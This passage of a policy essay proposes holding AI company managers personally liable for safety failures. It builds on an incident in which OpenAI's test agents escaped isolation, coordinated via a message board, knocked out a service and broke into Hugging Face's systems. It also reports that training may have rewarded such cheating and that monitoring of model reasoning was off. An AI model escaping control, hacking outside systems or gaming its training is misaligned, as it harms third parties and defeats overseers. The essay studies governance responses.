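- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and OpenAI resumed testing within days. The leaders who handled this incident did not know how agents had been using the message board.

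The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests, and disclosed its involvement two days later.

A supervisor would start with the statements of responsibilities and then ask each manager about a different part of the story.

| Manager | Main question | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Why did testing resume in July without closer monitoring? | The approval to restart; any discussion of monitoring |
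| Security | Had anyone tested the isolation against agents this capable? | Test results; the response to the June alert |
| Incident reporting | Why did the May warning not reach the leaders who needed it? | Messages between teams; the rules for passing on warnings |
| Training | Did anyone check what behaviour training had rewarded? | Reviews carried out during training |
| Chief executive | Did these managers have enough staff and authority? | Budget requests; records of disagreements |

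The manager responsible for internal use would probably face the hardest questions. OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests with reduced safeguards, which was to measure what the models could do, but that does not explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

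A supervisor could argue that a competent manager would have turned monitoring on before restarting tests that had just caused a service outage. The manager could reply that the security team had fixed every weakness it knew about. The estimate also relies on the monitoring system OpenAI has now, which may be better than the one it had in July.

The security manager could say that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, but that would not explain the response to the June alert. The training manager would have a stronger defence, because OpenAI did find that training may have reinforced this kind of cheating, but only after it used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring software. The incident reporting manager would have a mixed record. The May warning did not reach the right leaders, but OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public soon after it made the connection.

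Suppose the manager for internal use owned $100 million of shares, with $20 million of them in escrow. If the supervisor proved carelessness, it might take a quarter of the escrow, or $5 million, and bar the manager from approving tests for two years. If the manager had known about the May warning and approved the restart without asking about it, the supervisor could take the whole escrow and impose a longer ban. It could take nothing if the manager had asked the right questions and staff had given false assurances. By contrast, TSB's Carlos Abarca was fined £81,620 for relying too readily on a supplier's assurances.

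OpenAI does not name the people who made these decisions, and the records needed to judge whether any of them was careless are not public. State officials may see some of those records. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Founders who own shares and control votes

Bank pay rules reduce bonuses, but most of a founder's wealth is in shares they have owned for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. The Associated Press reported that investors paid $83 a share in November, which made each holding worth about $19.9 billion. A 20% escrow would hold about $4 billion of each founder's shares, and the supervisor could penalize a skipped test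 by ordering the transfer of one-twentieth of that amount, about $200 million.

A $200 million penalty is five times the $40 million penalty in the example, but the example may understate the gain from skipping a test. A 1% rise in the share price is worth about $200 million to each co-founder, so a gain of $20 million corresponds to a rise of only 0.1%. Skipping a test that would delay a major release could easily be worth more than that. With a 50% chance of detection, a $200 million penalty deters only gains below $100 million, so the supervisor would need much larger penalties for skipping the tests that are most expensive to wait for.

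Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. A founder who already counts those shares as given away would care less about losing them from escrow, but would also gain less personally from a higher share price. Such a founder may care more about running the company than about money, so a ban could deter them more than the loss of shares.

At most banks, the board decides whether to cut an executive's pay, so a founder who controls the board can block a cut. Anthropic's co-founders together own only about a tenth of the company, based on the figures in Lichtenberg's article. But they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest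 in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

The trust makes the board more likely to act against a founder. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The constructed regime therefore gives the escrow to an outside trustee and lets the supervisor order a forfeiture. A ban would also have to stop a founder from voting the special share, or the founder could keep directing the company from outside.

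Forcing founders to put shares they already own in escrow would probably lead to a legal challenge over property rights. A government could apply the rule only to new share awards, but that would miss most of the founders' wealth. Companies could also adopt escrow voluntarily, as some did with clawbacks before the law required them.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Since it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, Anthropic has been subject to Rule 10D-1, the American clawback rule that applies after accounting errors. If one of its models escaped from a test and did $1 billion of damage, executives would not have to return any pay under the rule as long as the accounts were right. Even after an accounting error, the rule would not cover the shares that founders received for starting the company, because they are not pay for meeting a financial target.

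The listing also increases executives' liability for what they tell investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, directors and the officers who sign a registration statement can owe damages to investors if it contains a material falsehood. Their main defence is to prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true, so the burden of proof is on them, as it would have been for bank managers under the UK's original rule. An executive who signed a false description of safety tests could owe damages even without intending to deceive anyone.

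But Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them.

A fall in the share price after a safety failure would also cost the founders money. But investors care about future profits, so the price may barely move if most of the harm falls on other people. Investors may even reward a company for releasing a model early. They also have little power to remove the founders, who can outvote them on most matters through a special share.

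### Harm on a scale that no court could deal with

An executive can be sued after a bank fails, but the worst AI disasters might leave no courts and no executive to sue. An executive who would die in such a disaster already has the strongest possible personal reason to avoid it, so the threat of a later penalty would add nothing.

Companies keep building AI systems that many experts consider dangerous. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%. The paper attributes much of the industry's underinvestment in safety to competition, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, said he had slowed his own work on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it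 or not".

A founder in that position resembles the participants in the Bank of England's experiment who had to beat others to earn a bonus. Malus restrained participants less under that condition. A required test should work better here than a penalty for failure because it delays every developer that must take it, though it would not delay a rival in a country without the rule.

Friedman would instead address competition by making the other developers pay when one causes more damage than it can cover, with the riskiest companies paying most. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. The arrangement would help after a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But Friedman notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a bill of that size could bankrupt the whole industry.

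### Standards, inspectors and borders

Banking supervisors can compare a manager's conduct with decades of practice in lending. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the care that developers of general-purpose models must take. It adds that courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but AI developers have few agreed standards. OpenAI's report on the July breach left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to advisers at the security research firm IANS (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

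Incidents help create a standard because they make it harder for the next manager to claim surprise. Two years before the July breach, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar accident, in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes and spreads. They thought the developer could be liable for carelessness. Axios reports that, after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A manager who runs a poorly monitored hacking test in 2027 will have much less excuse than one who did so in June 2026.

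Companies may also agree on rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards on 30 November. If most developers adopted such standards, a supervisor could use them to judge whether a senior manager took reasonable steps. But developers that set their own standard have a reason to keep it low, so the supervisor would need the power to demand more.

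Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model was adequate, and many of them work for developers. Friedman points out that the leading companies have more money and technical expertise than their regulators. Jahangir (2026) describes doubts that European regulators have the resources to enforce the EU AI Act in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A supervisor without enough experts would catch far fewer than half of all skipped tests.

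Outside researchers could do some of the inspections. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also plans to accept embedded evaluators. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them after an unwelcome report. In the hypothetical regime, the law would guarantee the assessors' access and require them to report skipped tests to the supervisor.

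A bank needs a local licence to take deposits, which gives regulators leverage over it. An AI developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. A government could require any company selling to its residents to name responsible managers, wherever they live. That would work for release decisions but less well for training or internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July breach, so a threat to block its sale would have had no effect.

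A foreign company might also name managers who lack real authority. Under OpenAI's framework, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. If they cannot stop a training run in California, making them personally liable would not make the run safer. Credit Suisse had a similar problem, with named managers in London and the group's leaders in Zurich. A regime would have to cover the executive who can stop the run. The United States could do this most easily, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and moving their staff and computers would be slow and expensive.

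### Decisions to hold back a model

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the report, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Under the hypothetical regime, the release manager would have been responsible for that decision. The same manager would have taken more personal risk in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. They would have needed a record of how the new model performed and why the results were good enough.

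Shelving a model does not necessarily stop a company's own staff from using it. The manager for internal use would have to decide separately whether employees could run GPT-6.1 Astra, for what tasks and with what monitoring. This decision is easier to overlook because no customer is waiting for it.

Some models are dangerous mainly because of what they can do. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level. The release manager would have to confirm that those safeguards worked before customers got access, and the security manager would have to protect the model from theft.

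After the July breach, OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The training manager would be accountable for the decision to restart it. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which is much of what a statement of responsibilities would record. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A supervisor could check compliance from the company's logs and would be likely to catch violations.

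On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. The training manager would be accountable for the decision to begin in January. If the company had listed in November the work it had to finish first, the supervisor could later tell whether training began because that work was done or because a rival had released something better.

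### Objections

A company might name a head of safety who has no power to stop a release, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The constructed regime is meant to prevent this by naming the most senior manager in each area and making anyone who overrules that manager responsible for the decision. It would also protect junior staff. The people on call on 27 June decided not to stop the test, but the supervisor would ask who had trained them and what rules they were following. Informal pressure is harder to deal with, because a founder who controls the votes can make their wishes clear without overruling anyone in writing.

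Personal liability could also make executives hide problems. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the breach two days after OpenAI disclosed it. But a month later, OpenAI published a detailed account in which it admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". An executive who might lose $5 million over that admission would have a strong reason to leave it out.

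American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for most pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI supervisor could similarly reduce penalties for prompt reports and treat hiding or destroying evidence as the most serious breach. Automatic records would also help. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve model weights and activity logs after certain incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Even with these measures, people would still have an incentive not to write down their doubts.

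Penalties that depend on conduct are less likely to drive away cautious leaders, because a careful person can make sure a required test takes place. Cautious people may still worry about the broader duty to act as a competent manager would, especially while nobody agrees on what that means.

Suppose a new model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a week, for example through better medicines. A six-week delay would cost $6 billion, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. A manager who could lose shares for releasing a model too early, but not for releasing it too late, might delay even for a much smaller reduction in risk.

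Founders and other large shareholders have a strong financial reason to release models, which works against the caution that personal liability encourages. A compliance officer on a fixed salary lacks that incentive, so giving that officer the release decision would probably produce more delay than giving it to the head of the business. To reduce delay, the supervisor could also set deadlines for its own reviews and drop tests that have never changed a decision.
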